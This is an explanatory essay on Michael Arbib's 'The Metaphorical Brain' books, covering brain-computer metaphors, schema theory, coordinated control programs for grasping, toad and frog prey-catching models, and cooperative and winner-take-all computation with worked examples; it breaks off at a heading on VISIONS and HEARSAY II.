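# Michael Arbib's "The Metaphorical Brain" books and the comparison of brains with computers

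## The two books and what Arbib meant by a metaphor

Michael Arbib, a mathematician turned brain theorist, compared brains with computers in two books, *The Metaphorical Brain: An Introduction to Cybernetics as Artificial Intelligence and Brain Theory* (1972) and *The Metaphorical Brain 2: Neural Networks and Beyond* (1989). He meant the comparison as a two-way metaphor, in which computers would help explain how brains work and brains would help engineers design better machines.

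Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. It typically studies feedback loops, in which a system compares its current state with a target and acts on the difference, as a thermostat does with room temperature and a person does when correcting a reach for a cup. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who named the field, was one of Arbib's advisers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Arbib received his doctorate in mathematics in 1963. Arbib also worked there with the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch. After five years at Stanford, he became the founding chairman of the computer science department at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 1970, and he moved to the University of Southern California in 1986. He calls the mathematical and computational study of how brains work "brain theory".

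McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts had devised a much simplified model of a nerve cell, the McCulloch-Pitts neuron. *Plural Embodiment(s) of Mind*, an article on the history of ideas about mind and body, describes each neuron as all-or-none, with a state of 0 or 1 determined by a logical operation on the 0s and 1s arriving from other neurons. For example, suppose a neuron has three input lines, a, b and c, and fires (outputs 1) whenever at least two of them carry a 1. When c is 0, the neuron fires only if a and b are both 1, so it computes "a and b". When c is 1, it fires if at least one of a and b is 1, so it computes "a or b".

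A neural network is a set of such units, or of more realistic ones, in which the outputs of some are the inputs of others. The term covers both living tissue and artificial imitations. The computer scientist John Barnden (1998), in his review *Michael A. Arbib, The Metaphorical Brain 2*, mentions a small network in the 1989 book that switches between "and" and "or" depending on one input line. Arbib's lesson was that nobody should expect the network to have one part for "and" and another for "or".

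A serial computer carries out one instruction after another, and a parallel computer carries out many at once. Parallelism can make adding long numbers much faster. The school method goes column by column from the right, because each column needs the carry from the one before, so the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of digits, n. A circuit with "carry look-ahead" works out the carries for many columns together, and its time grows only with the logarithm of n. For 64 binary digits, that means on the order of 6 stages instead of 64. Some steps must happen in order however much parallelism is available. For example, a person has to walk to a door before going through it.

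### From the 1972 book to the 1989 one

The 1972 book has 243 pages and its successor 458. Arbib said the later book combined two quests, to understand the human brain and to build intelligent machines, each offering "insights vital to the success of the other". He hoped that anyone who reads *Scientific American* could follow it, though he warned it was "by no means light reading". He also intended it for specialists in AI, robotics, cognitive science and neuroscience. Barnden thought the book could serve both groups, and that even a reader who rejected Arbib's whole theory could learn a good deal from the summaries of control theory, artificial neural networks and the nervous systems of frogs, toads and marine slugs.

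Barnden calls the 1989 book a radical revision. Arbib added much new material, renamed and elaborated some of his technical concepts, and wrote the book so that readers don't need to have read the first. Some of the new material reflects changes in neural network research. Three years before the first book, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had published *Perceptrons*, which many people took as proof that artificial neural networks must fail even on simple tasks. In *Schemas vs. Symbols* (2021), Arbib points out that their result covered only simple perceptrons, networks with one layer of adjustable connections. By 1989 the field had recovered, and the second book described Hopfield nets, Boltzmann machines and back-propagation nets, which rose to prominence in the 1980s. Arbib kept his central idea, writing that the book "reaffirms" cooperative computation, in which many simultaneously active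 units compete with and support one another until a result emerges.

Arbib later recast the 1972 book's "slide-box" metaphor in terms of schemas, his units of know-how for perceiving, acting or thinking. The original image suggests a stock of ready-made pictures from which the brain picks those that fit the scene. Arbib (1981), in *Perceptual Structures and Distributed Motor Control*, explained the new terms while presenting a model of vision that he and a colleague, Didday, had published in 1975. The slides in that model correspond to schemas, and the slide box corresponds to the place where the brain holds the assembled set of schemas currently in use.

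According to Barnden, the 1989 book supersedes this metaphor, though Arbib still found some use for it. A likely reason is that a slide is a still picture, whereas a schema in Arbib's later definition both stores knowledge and describes a process for applying it. A schema for a ball can therefore keep track of the ball's size, colour and velocity. A box is also a single place, but Arbib later allowed that one schema may spread over several regions of the brain.

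### Theories as metaphors

The word "metaphorical" in the title reflects a view of science. Barnden reports that Arbib regards any scientific theory as a metaphor for its target, and his own schema theory as a metaphor for the brain. West and Travis (1991), in *The Computational Metaphor and Artificial Intelligence*, discuss the example of the atom as a tiny solar system. This metaphor applied a few features of something familiar to something unknown, and physicists abandoned it as they learned about features of atoms that did not match. West and Travis measure the strength of a metaphor by the ratio of matching to non-matching features. A theory can then be useful even if it is partly false, and a critic can ask which features carry over.

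Arbib still holds that a theory has to leave things out, and that this is part of what makes it useful. Some neuroscientists now use AI to fit very detailed models to recordings of brain activity, and call the result a "digital twin" of the brain. Arbib (2025), in *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)*, doubts that an "overly isomorphic" twin, one that copies the brain too closely, would bring any understanding of how the brain works. He cites Jorge Luis Borges's story about a map as large as the country it depicts.

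In a 1980 passage that West and Travis reproduce, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued for a stricter approach, in which researchers take computation as a literal hypothesis about thinking. He argued that this would stop theorists from appealing to unspecified similarities, as they always can with a metaphor. West and Travis partly agree, but they reply that a metaphor should be taken literally only when observations keep matching it. They coin the word "paraphor" for a metaphor that people take literally just out of habit.

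Pylyshyn's worry does apply to Arbib. Barnden found schema theory "rather speculative", though supported by experiments in places, and he noted that Arbib offers no particular formalism for schemas, which leaves a lot of room for unspecified similarities. Arbib leaves less room where he ties a function to particular brain regions. He proposes testing such claims with lesion experiments, which examine what an animal can no longer do after a region is damaged, and changing the model if the prediction fails.

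Arbib's specific metaphor is the brain as a computer, though not a traditional serial one. That qualification put him at odds with Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, with whom he argued the matter several times between 1963 and the early 1990s. In Arbib's account, Newell held that pattern recognition, search, memory and inference can be characterised in the abstract, and that whatever one learns by programming them on a serial symbol processor also holds for the human mind. Arbib objects that a human brain has hundreds of regions active at the same time. He finds no detailed treatment of distributed processing in the tradition that began with the General Problem Solver, Newell and Simon's 1959 program.

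A psychologist who cares only about the sums can study either adding machine. But explaining why damage to one brain region spoils one ability but not another also requires getting the steps that produce the answer right.

Arbib also reverses the comparison. According to Barnden, he suggests in the final chapter of the 1989 book that future computers will work in the style of the brain "as construed through schema theory". West and Travis explain that such a reversal is unusual because a metaphor normally describes something strange in terms of something familiar. They would expect it to change direction only if people came to understand the strange thing better than the familiar one, and they count the computational metaphor as an apparent exception, rare in science. Nobody in 1989 understood brains as a whole better than computers, but for Arbib's purpose it was enough that animals could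 see and move about in cluttered surroundings far better than any robot of the time.

Barnden's wording needs a qualification, though, because a machine of this kind imitates a theory of the brain. If the machine works well, that is evidence that the design is good, but it leaves open whether the brain uses that design.

Many AI researchers opposed all such borrowing with the slogan that aeroplanes don't flap their wings. Arbib answers that aeroplanes and birds share a science, aerodynamics, whose concept of lift applies to both. Aerodynamics then explains their different strategies by the surfaces of their wings and the way air moves across them. He hoped that schemas could be the corresponding concept for minds, with neuroscientists explaining how brains realise them and engineers free to realise them some other way. Similarly, West and Travis argue that instead of saying the mind is a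 computer, we should say that minds and machines are both instances of a single, more abstract kind of thing.

The title also refers to what brains do. Barnden reports that Arbib casts the brain's own schemas as metaphorical constructions of chunks of reality. A person's schema for trees holds what the person needs to recognise trees and deal with them, rather than a copy of a tree, much as the solar-system picture held a few features of the atom. Arbib thought of language in the same way, and wrote in an endnote that "there is no dividing line that sets off the literal from the metaphorical". This fits well with his view of science, since scientists presumably build their theories out of the same partial constructions. But if all knowledge is metaphorical, calling the brain-computer comparison a metaphor does nothing to show whether it is a good one.

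### Is the brain a computer?

The standard version of the comparison is simpler than Arbib's. Its core idea, according to *Information Processing*, an article on the language of cognitive psychology, is that the mind functions like a digital computer and that mental states and processes are computational. The vocabulary spread quickly. A search of the psychology database PsycINFO for "encoding" found nothing from before 1950 and 578 entries from 1956 to 1973.

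Kelty-Stephen, Cisek and colleagues (2022), in *In search for an alternative to the computer metaphor of the mind*, think researchers have pushed the comparison far enough to find its limits. By a computer they mean a machine that stores symbolic representations at physical addresses in a memory, retrieves them and processes them by algorithms. They accept that people sometimes work like this, for instance when using paper. But they think it is probably circular to explain intelligence by pointing to an organ that "computes", and they suspect that some functions of mind and brain are not computable at all. Eight groups of authors offer replacements. One describes the brain as a control system and another as a "fractal antenna", while others draw on resonance or on structures that organise themselves in a flow of energy.

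Kelty-Stephen and colleagues cite a 1975 paper by Arbib as an example of the computational view, but their description of a computer fits his theory badly. He is closer to the critics than to the view they attack in how he treats knowledge and movement. He rejects the idea of a passive store of knowledge with an inference engine that operates on it. He holds instead that the brain represents the world in the pattern of relationships among many partial representations. His theory also already includes one of the proposed replacements, since he describes a motor schema, the kind that governs movement, as basically a control system.

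The charge of circularity is more awkward for Arbib, because a two-way metaphor makes circular reasoning easy. If an engineer builds a machine according to a theory of the brain, and a theorist then cites the machine in support of that theory, the reasoning is circular. Avoiding this requires evidence about brains themselves, such as the lesion experiments.

Appealing to parallelism does not answer the claim that some brain processes are noncomputable. Given enough time and memory, a serial computer can reproduce whatever a parallel digital computer does, so parallelism cannot make a noncomputable process computable. The claim does need a convincing example, however. One candidate comes from *Current thoughts on the brain-computer analogy*, a collection of articles edited by Matassi, Martinez and Mishra (2023), in which Patrick Fraser, Ricard Solé and Gemma De las Cuevas ask why a brain,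 and not a computer, can make sense of the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). Current language models can explain in words what is wrong with that sentence, so the example would have to rest on more than that ability.

In the same collection, Romain Brette asks what a computer is. As Matassi and colleagues summarise him, he also asks what a program in the brain would be and who would program it. These questions about programs apply to Arbib, because one of his main concepts is the "coordinated control program", a set of linked schemas that activate one another and exchange signals. Barnden notes that Arbib defended the looseness of "schema" by observing that computer scientists are equally vague about what a program is in general.

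According to Arbib, the brain has no programmer, because new schemas form out of old ones and learning adjusts them. It is harder to say what the program is. In the three-input unit, the signal on line c determines whether the unit computes "and" or "or". That signal could be called an instruction or another piece of data, and nothing in the unit determines which it is, whereas the design of a laptop's processor determines what counts as an instruction.

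In the title of their article, Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap call the debate useless and a matter of semantics. They think the answer depends on what "computer" means, and this does settle much of the dispute. If a computer is a machine with symbols in an addressed memory, Arbib and Kelty-Stephen's group can agree that the brain is not one. If it is any physical system that computes functions, most neuroscientists would agree that the brain is one, but not much follows from that. The choice between a serial and a distributed account is not just semantic, however, because it leads researchers to build different models and run different experiments.

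Another objection from the collection probably bears on Arbib more directly than any of these. M. Chirimuuta sees several limitations in the assumption that brains, like computers and other complex artefacts, can be described at multiple levels. A programmer can ignore a computer's transistors because engineers designed the machine to make that possible, but nobody designed the brain to be easy to theorise about. Arbib depends on something similar being true of brains. Barnden says a strong theme of the 1989 book is the need for tools that describe computation at levels above the neural network, and a parallel brain could lack such levels as easily as a serial one.

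Computers have changed since Arbib made his proviso. He notes in his 2025 article that the success of today's AI depends on graphics processors, which carry out the massively parallel computations of artificial neural networks. Parallelism therefore no longer distinguishes the brain from the leading machines. Arbib still considers large language models "very different from biological brains". He describes the brain as a system of systems, including the cerebral cortex, basal ganglia, cerebellum, hippocampus and spinal cord, each with its own connections, cell types and ways of changing with experience. He wants to know why these regions differ so much and whether artificial systems would need a similar variety of parts.

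## Schemas: how perception serves action

Arbib describes the work of the brain's many systems in terms of schemas, each of which combines some knowledge with a process for applying it. A person's schema for chairs contains general knowledge about chairs and a way of spotting one. In a room with four chairs, four copies of this schema would be active at once. Arbib calls each copy a schema instance, and each instance tracks the position and size of its own chair. Barnden explains that the stored schemas form the long-term part of a person's model of the world, while the currently active instances form the short-term part.

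A perceptual schema detects a particular kind of thing, which can be a simple visual feature or a whole category of objects. A motor schema controls a kind of movement. Each instance of a schema has an activity level. In a perceptual schema this level represents confidence that the thing is there, and in a motor schema it can represent readiness to take control of the body. *Neurorobotics*, a survey by Arbib, Metta and van der Smagt of robot designs inspired by nervous systems, contrasts schema theory with ordinary control theory, which concentrates on a few basic controllers, such as one for walking. Schema theory needs many motor schemas, for skills like peeling an apple or changing a light bulb, and each relies on perceptual schemas for information about the object.

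A schema assemblage is a group of schema instances working together. An assemblage can become a new schema, and practice can tune it until it runs as a single skill. Arbib therefore assumes no fixed list of basic schemas.

Psychologists used the word "schema" long before Arbib did. Arbib's *In Search of the Person* builds on the work of Jean Piaget, who studied how children learn. Piaget called it assimilation when a child fits something new into an existing schema, and accommodation when the schema changes to suit the new thing. For example, a baby who can grasp a rattle may grasp a spoon the same way, then adjust the grip to its thin handle. Barnden reports that Arbib occasionally appeals to both ideas, but Barnden couldn't tell how Arbib's schemas resemble Piaget's or differ from them. One difference is probably the timescale. Piaget mostly wanted to explain how abilities develop over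 months and years, while Arbib also wants to explain which schemas are active, and what signals pass between them, during the second or so it takes to pick up the spoon.

Marvin Minsky's "frames" are a closer comparison. *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (Minsky, 1974) defines a frame as a data structure for a stereotyped situation, such as a child's birthday party. Its slots for details normally contain default values until better information replaces them. Someone who hears about a birthday party may assume that there was a cake, then drop the assumption on learning that there were only sandwiches.

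The difference between frames and schemas is only partly one between data and processes, because Minsky attached information about how to use a frame to the frame itself. He did admit that he often proposed representations without specifying the processes that would use them. Minsky and Arbib disagreed more clearly about parallelism. Minsky accepted that parallel processing might help to detect simple visual features, but he suspected "fundamental limitations" in its usefulness at higher levels. He thought a serial process could be fast enough if it selected large, ready-made structures, and that this could explain why we seem to take in a room at a glance. In Arbib's theory, many schema instances compete and cooperate at the same time, at high levels as well as low ones. Arbib considers his schemas more like the "agents" of Minsky's Society of Mind, which describes the mind as a society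 of simpler parts.

### Action-oriented perception

Action-oriented perception extracts the information an animal or robot needs for what it may do next. Arbib and colleagues give the example of picking up an apple or a ball, where the object's size is crucial but its identity may not matter. Similarly, someone who wants to push a toy car needs to see how the wheels are placed, because that determines which way the car will roll, but doesn't need to recognise the make. The psychologist James Gibson called features that are relevant to action "affordances".

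Some actions need surprisingly little information. A bee, for example, can land without working out its speed or its height separately. When it flies over flat ground, the image of the ground moves across its eye at a rate of roughly v/h, where v is the bee's speed and h is its height. Arbib and colleagues describe experiments by Srinivasan, Zhang and Chahl, who found that a landing bee keeps this rate constant. If v/h always equals some constant k, then v = kh, so a bee that has come down to half its original height has also slowed to half its original speed, and it is hardly moving when it touches down.

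Barnden adds that an animal can find its way between objects by knowing where they are, without knowing what they are, and that Arbib presents evidence of separate brain systems for locating and recognising objects. Neuroscientists later described a similar division in monkeys and humans. A pathway through the parietal lobe, near the top of the brain, guides action on objects, and a lower pathway through the temporal lobe recognises them. The two interact in normal behaviour. The division fits Arbib's view well, but it doesn't show that all perception serves action.

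Arbib's definition of action makes that broader claim hard to test. According to Barnden, Arbib counts internal actions, such as updating one's model of the world, as well as bodily movements. But nearly any perception updates the model, so it is hard to think of one that would count against the claim. The narrower claim, that different movements require different information about the same object, is easier to test and has better support.

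Arbib also describes the converse, perception-oriented action, in which an animal acts to perceive better. The basic example is moving the eyes or head. Another is whisking, in which a rat sweeps its whiskers back and forth to feel its surroundings. Arbib singled out a talk on whisking as one of the few at a 2024 workshop on AI and neuroscience that dealt with movement.

Barnden pointed out that Arbib had neglected his own principle that perception serves action. The 1989 book discusses VISIONS, a computer program that interprets pictures. In one picture, VISIONS missed a mailbox and failed to identify a white patch behind a tree as part of a house. Arbib discussed changes that would make the program notice such things spontaneously. Barnden had studied the same picture closely and hadn't noticed either of them until he read Arbib's discussion. If perception serves action, missing a mailbox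 is a failure only when the viewer needs to find one.

### Reaching for an object

A coordinated control program is a set of linked schemas that is part flowchart and part control diagram. The flowchart part shows which schema activates which, and the control part shows the signals that pass continuously between them. Arbib's original example, in *Perceptual Structures and Distributed Motor Control*, is a program for reaching out and grasping an object that one can see. He based it on measurements of human movements by Marc Jeannerod and B. Biguer. Suppose that the object is a small bottle lying on a table. The program then runs as follows:

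1. An activation signal starts a visual search, and a perceptual schema finds the bottle's location.
2. A second perceptual schema estimates the bottle's size, and a third estimates its orientation.
3. Two motor schemas run in parallel. The reaching schema uses the location to move the arm, in a fast phase followed by a slow one. Meanwhile the grasping schema uses the size to open the fingers by the right amount, and the orientation to rotate the hand.
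4. The end of the fast phase of the reach triggers the last stage of the grasping schema. The fingers then close around the bottle, guided by touch.

The grasping schema can prepare the hand early, but it doesn't start the final grip until it receives the signal from the reaching schema. The two phases of the reach resemble a general arrangement that Arbib describes in the same chapter, in which commands computed in advance bring a movement "into the right ballpark" while the error is large, and feedback makes the fine adjustments once the error is small.

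In a later chapter on hand movements, Arbib contrasts programs of this kind with a stereotyped list of movements. Some patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, behave rather as if they were following such a list. Arbib and colleagues describe how such a patient can still reach for an object and fit the hand to its size, but may start shaping the hand to grasp the object only after the thumb touches it. This is good evidence that the brain handles the timing of the two movements at least partly separately from the movements themselves. It doesn't show that the end of the fast phase is the signal healthy people use.

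Measurements of healthy people fit the program reasonably well. *A kinematic and EMG dataset of online adjustment of reach-to-grasp movements* divides the action into three phases. The hand begins to open while the arm is still speeding up, reaches its widest opening about halfway through the arm's deceleration, and closes during the rest of it. So the two movements overlap, and the hand closes only after the fastest part of the reach.

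The same researchers also changed the object's size or distance a fraction of a second after the movement had begun. These changes are a harder test for the 1981 program. If the object suddenly becomes larger, the hand needs more time to open, but the program cannot slow the arm because its signal runs only from the reaching schema to the grasping schema. Bruce Hoff and Arbib later built a model that takes into account the time each movement still needs, and used it to explain how people adjust.

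A more basic challenge is that there may be no separate grasping schema. Oztop, Arbib and Bradley (2004) discuss a proposal by Jeroen Smeets and Eli Brenner that grasping is just reaching with the fingers, in which each finger moves to its own target on the object's surface. On this account the brain wouldn't need to estimate the bottle's size as a separate quantity, because the distance between the two targets already determines how far the fingers must open. Oztop and colleagues say that most researchers still favour separate but coordinated controllers, and that neither theory explains how infants develop the ability to grasp.

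Arbib and colleagues think later discoveries about the brain support the 1981 program, because neuroscientists found perceptual schemas for grasping in AIP, a small area of the parietal cortex, and motor schemas for grasping in F5, an area of the premotor cortex. These findings count in favour of a separate grasping system, but "schema" is Arbib's own interpretation of what these areas do, and Smeets and Brenner could presumably say that the same areas guide the fingers to their targets.

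### Virtual fingers

A person can write their name on a wall with a paintbrush tied to a long pole, and the result will look somewhat like their usual handwriting, even though the muscles involved are quite different from those that move a pen. According to Barnden, Arbib explains this by supposing that the brain has high-level motor schemas and "interpreters", one for each of many systems in the body. The schema specifies the shape of the signature, and the interpreter for the arm converts this into movements, even if the arm has never written the signature before.

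Arbib applies the same idea to the hand. A virtual finger is one or more real fingers that act as a unit, or it can be the palm. To pinch a coin, a person might press the thumb against a virtual finger that consists of the index finger alone. To hold a hammer, the person might press the thumb against the palm.

Barnden's example is picking up a mug. The handle of an espresso cup may have room for one finger, and that of a beer mug for four. A motor schema that lists real fingers would need a different version for each. A schema written in terms of virtual fingers can require that one virtual finger go through the handle, and an interpreter then selects the real fingers based on the mug's features.

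This makes the schema much simpler but moves the hard part into the interpreter. Barnden notes that Arbib suggests which brain regions might be involved but doesn't propose a circuit that could assign virtual fingers to real ones as the situation changes.

### The toad and its obstacles

Barnden reports that Arbib explains how a toad catches its prey by giving it separate perceptual schemas for barriers, chasms and "free prey", which is prey with no obstacle in the way. Barnden objects that Arbib gives no argument for having three schemas, when a single one might produce different behaviour in different conditions. He accepts that Arbib may be right about toads but doubts that such a neat division would work for other animals and activities.

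Arbib and colleagues describe a model of frogs, built by Arbib and Donald House, that helps to assess this objection. In one version, prey excites a broad range of possible directions of movement, most strongly the direction toward the prey. A barrier inhibits the directions it blocks. The model adds the two effects and chooses the direction with the highest total. The invented numbers below show how this works for prey straight ahead and a barrier that extends to the left.

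| Direction | 40° left | 20° left | Straight ahead | 20° right | 40° right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of prey | 5 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Effect of barrier | −6 | −6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 5 |

The frog turns 20° to the right because of the barrier, towards the gap nearest the prey. Without the barrier, it would go straight ahead, where the effect of the prey is strongest. The same process produces both behaviours, and no part of it has to detect that the prey is unobstructed.

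So Barnden seems to be right about the free-prey schema, at least if toads work like this model. But the model still represents prey and barriers separately, so it doesn't reduce them to a single schema. A chasm might also need its own schema, particularly if the animal jumps instead of going round. Behaviour alone may not settle how many schemas there are. In his 1981 chapter, for example, Arbib drew two different coordinated control programs for one pointing task. One is a chain of six separate pointing movements, and the other is a single controller that repeatedly receives a new target.

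### Schemas and brain regions

Arbib warns that counting schemas by looking for them in the brain won't be straightforward, because one schema may involve several brain regions and one region may serve many schemas. The McCulloch-Pitts neuron that fires when a + b + c ≥ 2 computes "a and b" when c = 0 and "a or b" when c = 1. This neuron and Arbib's own small network both show how one piece of machinery can do two jobs.

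The unit also shows how lesion experiments, which Arbib recommends for locating schemas, can mislead. If damage leaves c stuck at 0, the neuron can still compute "and" but not "or", and if different damage leaves c stuck at 1, it can still compute "or" but not "and". A researcher who saw both cases might well conclude that the two abilities have separate circuits, even though a single neuron computes both. Arbib's method allows for such mistakes to some extent, since he expects researchers to revise the model and test it again.

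A crude measure can also make an ability seem more widely spread across the brain than it is. Karl Lashley's experiments on rats with brain lesions are often cited as evidence that the ability to learn a maze is spread widely across the brain. Barnden says that Arbib describes a repetition of these experiments in which researchers distinguished several kinds of impairment instead of using one overall score. Some rats tended to turn left, for example, while others were easily distracted. Specific lesions seemed to cause specific problems, which the overall score had hidden.

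A more serious problem for schema theory is how the brain could run several instances of one schema. A computer can run many copies of a program, but a brain can't quickly grow another copy of a circuit whenever a new chair comes into view. Arbib admits that he has no account of how neural circuits could run several instances, and Barnden agrees that the issue is fundamental. The best-developed applications of the theory avoid the problem. The toad's barrier schema, for example, has only one instance, which exists permanently.

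At a 1993 workshop, Arbib suggested that an instance might often be just a stored set of values, such as the position and size of one chair. Only the schema itself would be active, and it would use one set of values at a time. Barnden calls this a major shift. The change would make the theory easier to reconcile with real neurons, but the brain would have to deal with the four chairs one after another, which would bring this part of Arbib's theory closer to the serial processing that Minsky favoured.

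It is hard to say how much the theory would lose from such a change, because Arbib's book gives no fixed formalism for schemas. Barnden complains that readers have to work out what schemas are from the examples. Arbib replies that "program" is an equally general term. That is fair, but a computer scientist who needs precision can turn to a particular programming language, and schema theory needs something similar. Damian Lyons and Arbib developed a language called RS, short for "robot schemas", which Arbib used to clarify what it means to create or remove a schema instance, or to combine several into an assemblage. RS can make the theory's terms precise, but it was designed for programming robots and does not show that brains follow the same rules.

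## Cooperative computation: how many units decide without a central controller

Because many schema instances can be active at once, Arbib needs to explain how they reach a single decision. His answer is cooperative computation, in which the instances compete with and support one another. Barnden notes that Arbib uses the term at three scales. It usually refers to schema instances, but he also applies it to whole brain modules and to the units of a neural network.

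In cooperative computation, each unit keeps adjusting its activity in response to other units, and the answer is the pattern they settle into. This requires more than parallel processing. A graphics chip that brightens a photograph works on thousands of pixels at once, but what happens to one pixel has no effect on the others.

Distributed control is a broader idea than cooperative computation, because it requires only that no central unit decides for all the others. Cooperative computation achieves this through competition and mutual support among the units. The program for grasping a bottle has a simple kind of distributed control, since the reaching schema itself triggers the final grip, but the reaching and grasping schemas never compete.

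### Winner-take-all networks

*Rana computatrix to human language* (Arbib, 2003) describes experiments in which David Ingle showed frogs two fly-like objects, each of which would have made the frog snap if shown alone. The frog snapped at one of them, did nothing, or snapped at the empty space between them. Didday published a simple model of how the frog chooses in 1976, and Shun-ichi Amari and Arbib analysed a variant mathematically in 1977. Arbib considers each model a prototype of the winner-take-all network, in which rival units inhibit one another until only one stays active.

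Weitzenfeld (2001), in *NSL Lenguaje de Simulación de Redes Neuronales*, gives equations for a network of this kind, based on Didday's model. It has n competing units and one extra unit that inhibits them all. In ordinary notation, the equations are:

τ₁ duᵢ/dt = −uᵢ + w₁f(uᵢ) − w₂g(v) − h₁ + sᵢ

τ₂ dv/dt = −v + w₃[f(u₁) + … + f(uₙ)] − h₂

The symbols have these meanings:

- uᵢ is the internal activity of competing unit i, and v is that of the inhibitory unit.
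- sᵢ is the outside input to unit i, such as the strength of the evidence for a fly in one direction.
- f(uᵢ) is the unit's output, which is 1 if uᵢ is positive (the unit is "on") and 0 otherwise.
- g(v) is the inhibitory unit's output, which equals v if v is positive and 0 otherwise.
- w₁ is the strength with which a unit excites itself, w₂ the strength of the inhibition, and w₃ the strength with which each competing unit excites the inhibitory one.
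- h₁ and h₂ are thresholds, with h₁ at least 0 and h₂ at least 0 but less than 1.
- τ₁ and τ₂ are time constants, which set how quickly the activities change.

Weitzenfeld ran the network with ten competing units. One had an input of 1.0, another had 0.5 and the rest had none. Only the unit with the largest input ended up on. To see why, suppose the other quantities have these invented values: all three weights are 1, h₁ is 0.1 and h₂ is 0.5.

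1. At first there is no inhibition, so the two units with inputs turn on. The other eight stay off.
2. With two units on, v rises towards 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.
3. The stronger unit's activity moves towards 1 − 1.5 − 0.1 + 1.0 = 0.4, so it stays on. The weaker unit's activity moves towards 1 − 1.5 − 0.1 + 0.5 = −0.1, so it turns off.
4. With one unit on, v falls to 0.5 and the winner's activity rises to 1.4. The loser no longer excites itself, so it stays at −0.5 − 0.1 + 0.5 = −0.1 even though the inhibition is now weaker.

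The inhibitory unit has connections to and from every competitor, but it responds only to how many units are on, and it sends them all the same signal. It isn't a central controller, because it has no information about which competitor is ahead.

The network doesn't always pick one winner. If the weaker input rises from 0.5 to 0.9, that unit's activity moves towards 0.3 in step 3, and both units stay on. Stronger inhibition could separate them, but it could also turn both off. Yuille and Grzywacz (1989), in *A Winner-Take-All Mechanism Based on Presynaptic Inhibition Feedback*, noted that some earlier networks worked only if the winner was well ahead. In their alternative, each unit's output inhibits the inputs to its rivals, and they proved that this can suppress the losers as completely as one likes. For a model of frogs, though, the failures may be an advantage. Two active units could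 send conflicting commands to the turning circuit, which Arbib suggests might make an animal turn in the average direction. A frog with no active unit would do nothing.

Self-excitation also gives the network a memory. If the stronger input disappears after its unit has won, the winner stays on at 1 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and the rival stays off, even though the rival now has the larger input. Arbib and Didday (1971), in *The Organization of Action-Oriented Memory for a Perceiving System*, had already proposed that short-term memory consists of maintained activity that may suit the surroundings without matching the current sensory input. Such a memory would help a frog when its fly has passed behind a leaf, but not when the fly has left.

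Later work has found other ways in which the outcome depends on more than the inputs. *Invariance of Competition Outcomes in Hypergraph Competitive Dynamics* (2026) describes simulations of ten competing neurons. When each neuron inhibited itself much more than it inhibited its rivals, several stayed active. With stronger mutual inhibition, only the neuron with the largest input won. When mutual inhibition was stronger still, the only winner was a neuron with a smaller input.

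The network in *Winner-Take-All Computation in Spiking Neural Networks* (2019) relies on chance to choose between equal competitors. One inhibitory neuron tends to fire when at least one competitor has fired, and a second tends to fire only when at least two have. Their combined inhibition makes competitors drop out at random, and if all of them do, the competition restarts. When just one is left, the second inhibitory neuron stops firing and the winner's self-excitation offsets the remaining inhibition. The time needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of competitors. For example, if half of them dropped out at each step, a thousand would shrink to about one in ten steps.

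Brains may or may not contain such circuits, but the layout is at least plausible. A real neuron normally either excites other neurons or inhibits them, so competing excitatory neurons need an inhibitory neuron to suppress one another. *Competition, stability, and functionality in excitatory-inhibitory neural circuits* (2025) analyses this arrangement, with any number of excitatory neurons around a single inhibitory one.

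### Cooperation between brain modules

Toads provide an example at the scale of brain modules. A toad approaches small moving objects, which are usually food, and avoids large ones, which may be predators. A first model assigned each job to one region. The tectum, a visual centre in the midbrain, would detect small moving objects and trigger approach, while the pretectum, just in front of it, would detect large ones and trigger avoidance. The model predicted that a toad with a damaged pretectum would ignore large moving objects, but Jörg-Peter Ewert found that such toads approached them.

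Arbib describes a revised model that fits this result. In this model, the tectum responds to moving objects of any size. When the pretectum detects a large one, it triggers avoidance and inhibits approach. No region singles out small moving objects by itself, and the toad can do so only because the two regions interact. The pretectum can override the tectum, but it isn't a general controller, since it plays no part in choosing between two flies.

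Modules can also support each other. Barnden's *The centrality of instantiations* (1987) discusses a model of Arbib's in which two subsystems cooperate to judge depth. One compares the images in the two eyes, and the other uses the focusing of the lens. The two methods are likely to make different mistakes, so a depth estimate is more trustworthy when both support it. Barnden thinks each subsystem can count as the only instance of its own schema, so the line between modules and schema instances isn't sharp.

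Cooperation between modules assumes that different parts of the brain do different things. Lashley's maze experiments seemed to count against this. He concluded that a rat's loss of ability depended on how much cortex he had removed rather than where ("mass action"), and that the parts of an area could stand in for one another ("equipotentiality"). But a later repetition linked specific lesions to specific problems, which suggests that maze running is distributed because many specialised parts contribute to it, not because every part does a little of everything.

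### Foliage or ice cream?

Arbib's example of cooperative computation among schemas is an ambiguous picture. As Barnden describes it, one region could be the foliage of a tree or a blob of ice cream, and the region next to it could be a tree trunk or an ice-cream cone. Each possibility activates a schema instance. The foliage and ice-cream instances compete, as do the trunk and cone instances, because a region can't be both. The foliage and trunk instances support each other, as do the ice-cream and cone instances.

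The numbers below are invented confidence levels for the four instances. At every step, each instance's level rises by 0.2 times its partner's level and falls by 0.3 times its rival's, and all four levels change at once. In the first step, for example, foliage goes from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.44.

| Step | Foliage | Ice cream | Trunk | Cone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
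| 1 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.06 |

Ice cream starts ahead of foliage, but foliage is ahead by the third step because the trunk supports foliage more than the cone supports ice cream. If the trunk had started at 0.3, the same as the cone, ice cream would have kept its lead.

The tree pair starts with a combined value of 1.1, against 0.9 for the ice-cream pair, and under this rule its lead grows by half at each step. The better overall interpretation wins even though no unit adds up these totals and each instance responds only to its own partner and rival. A working system would also need to keep the values within limits, since the cone's value would fall below zero at the next step.

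Arbib adds that losing instances may keep some activity, which can affect later behaviour. Someone who has settled on "tree" might therefore switch to "ice cream" fairly quickly on seeing it drip.

### VISIONS and HEARSAY II

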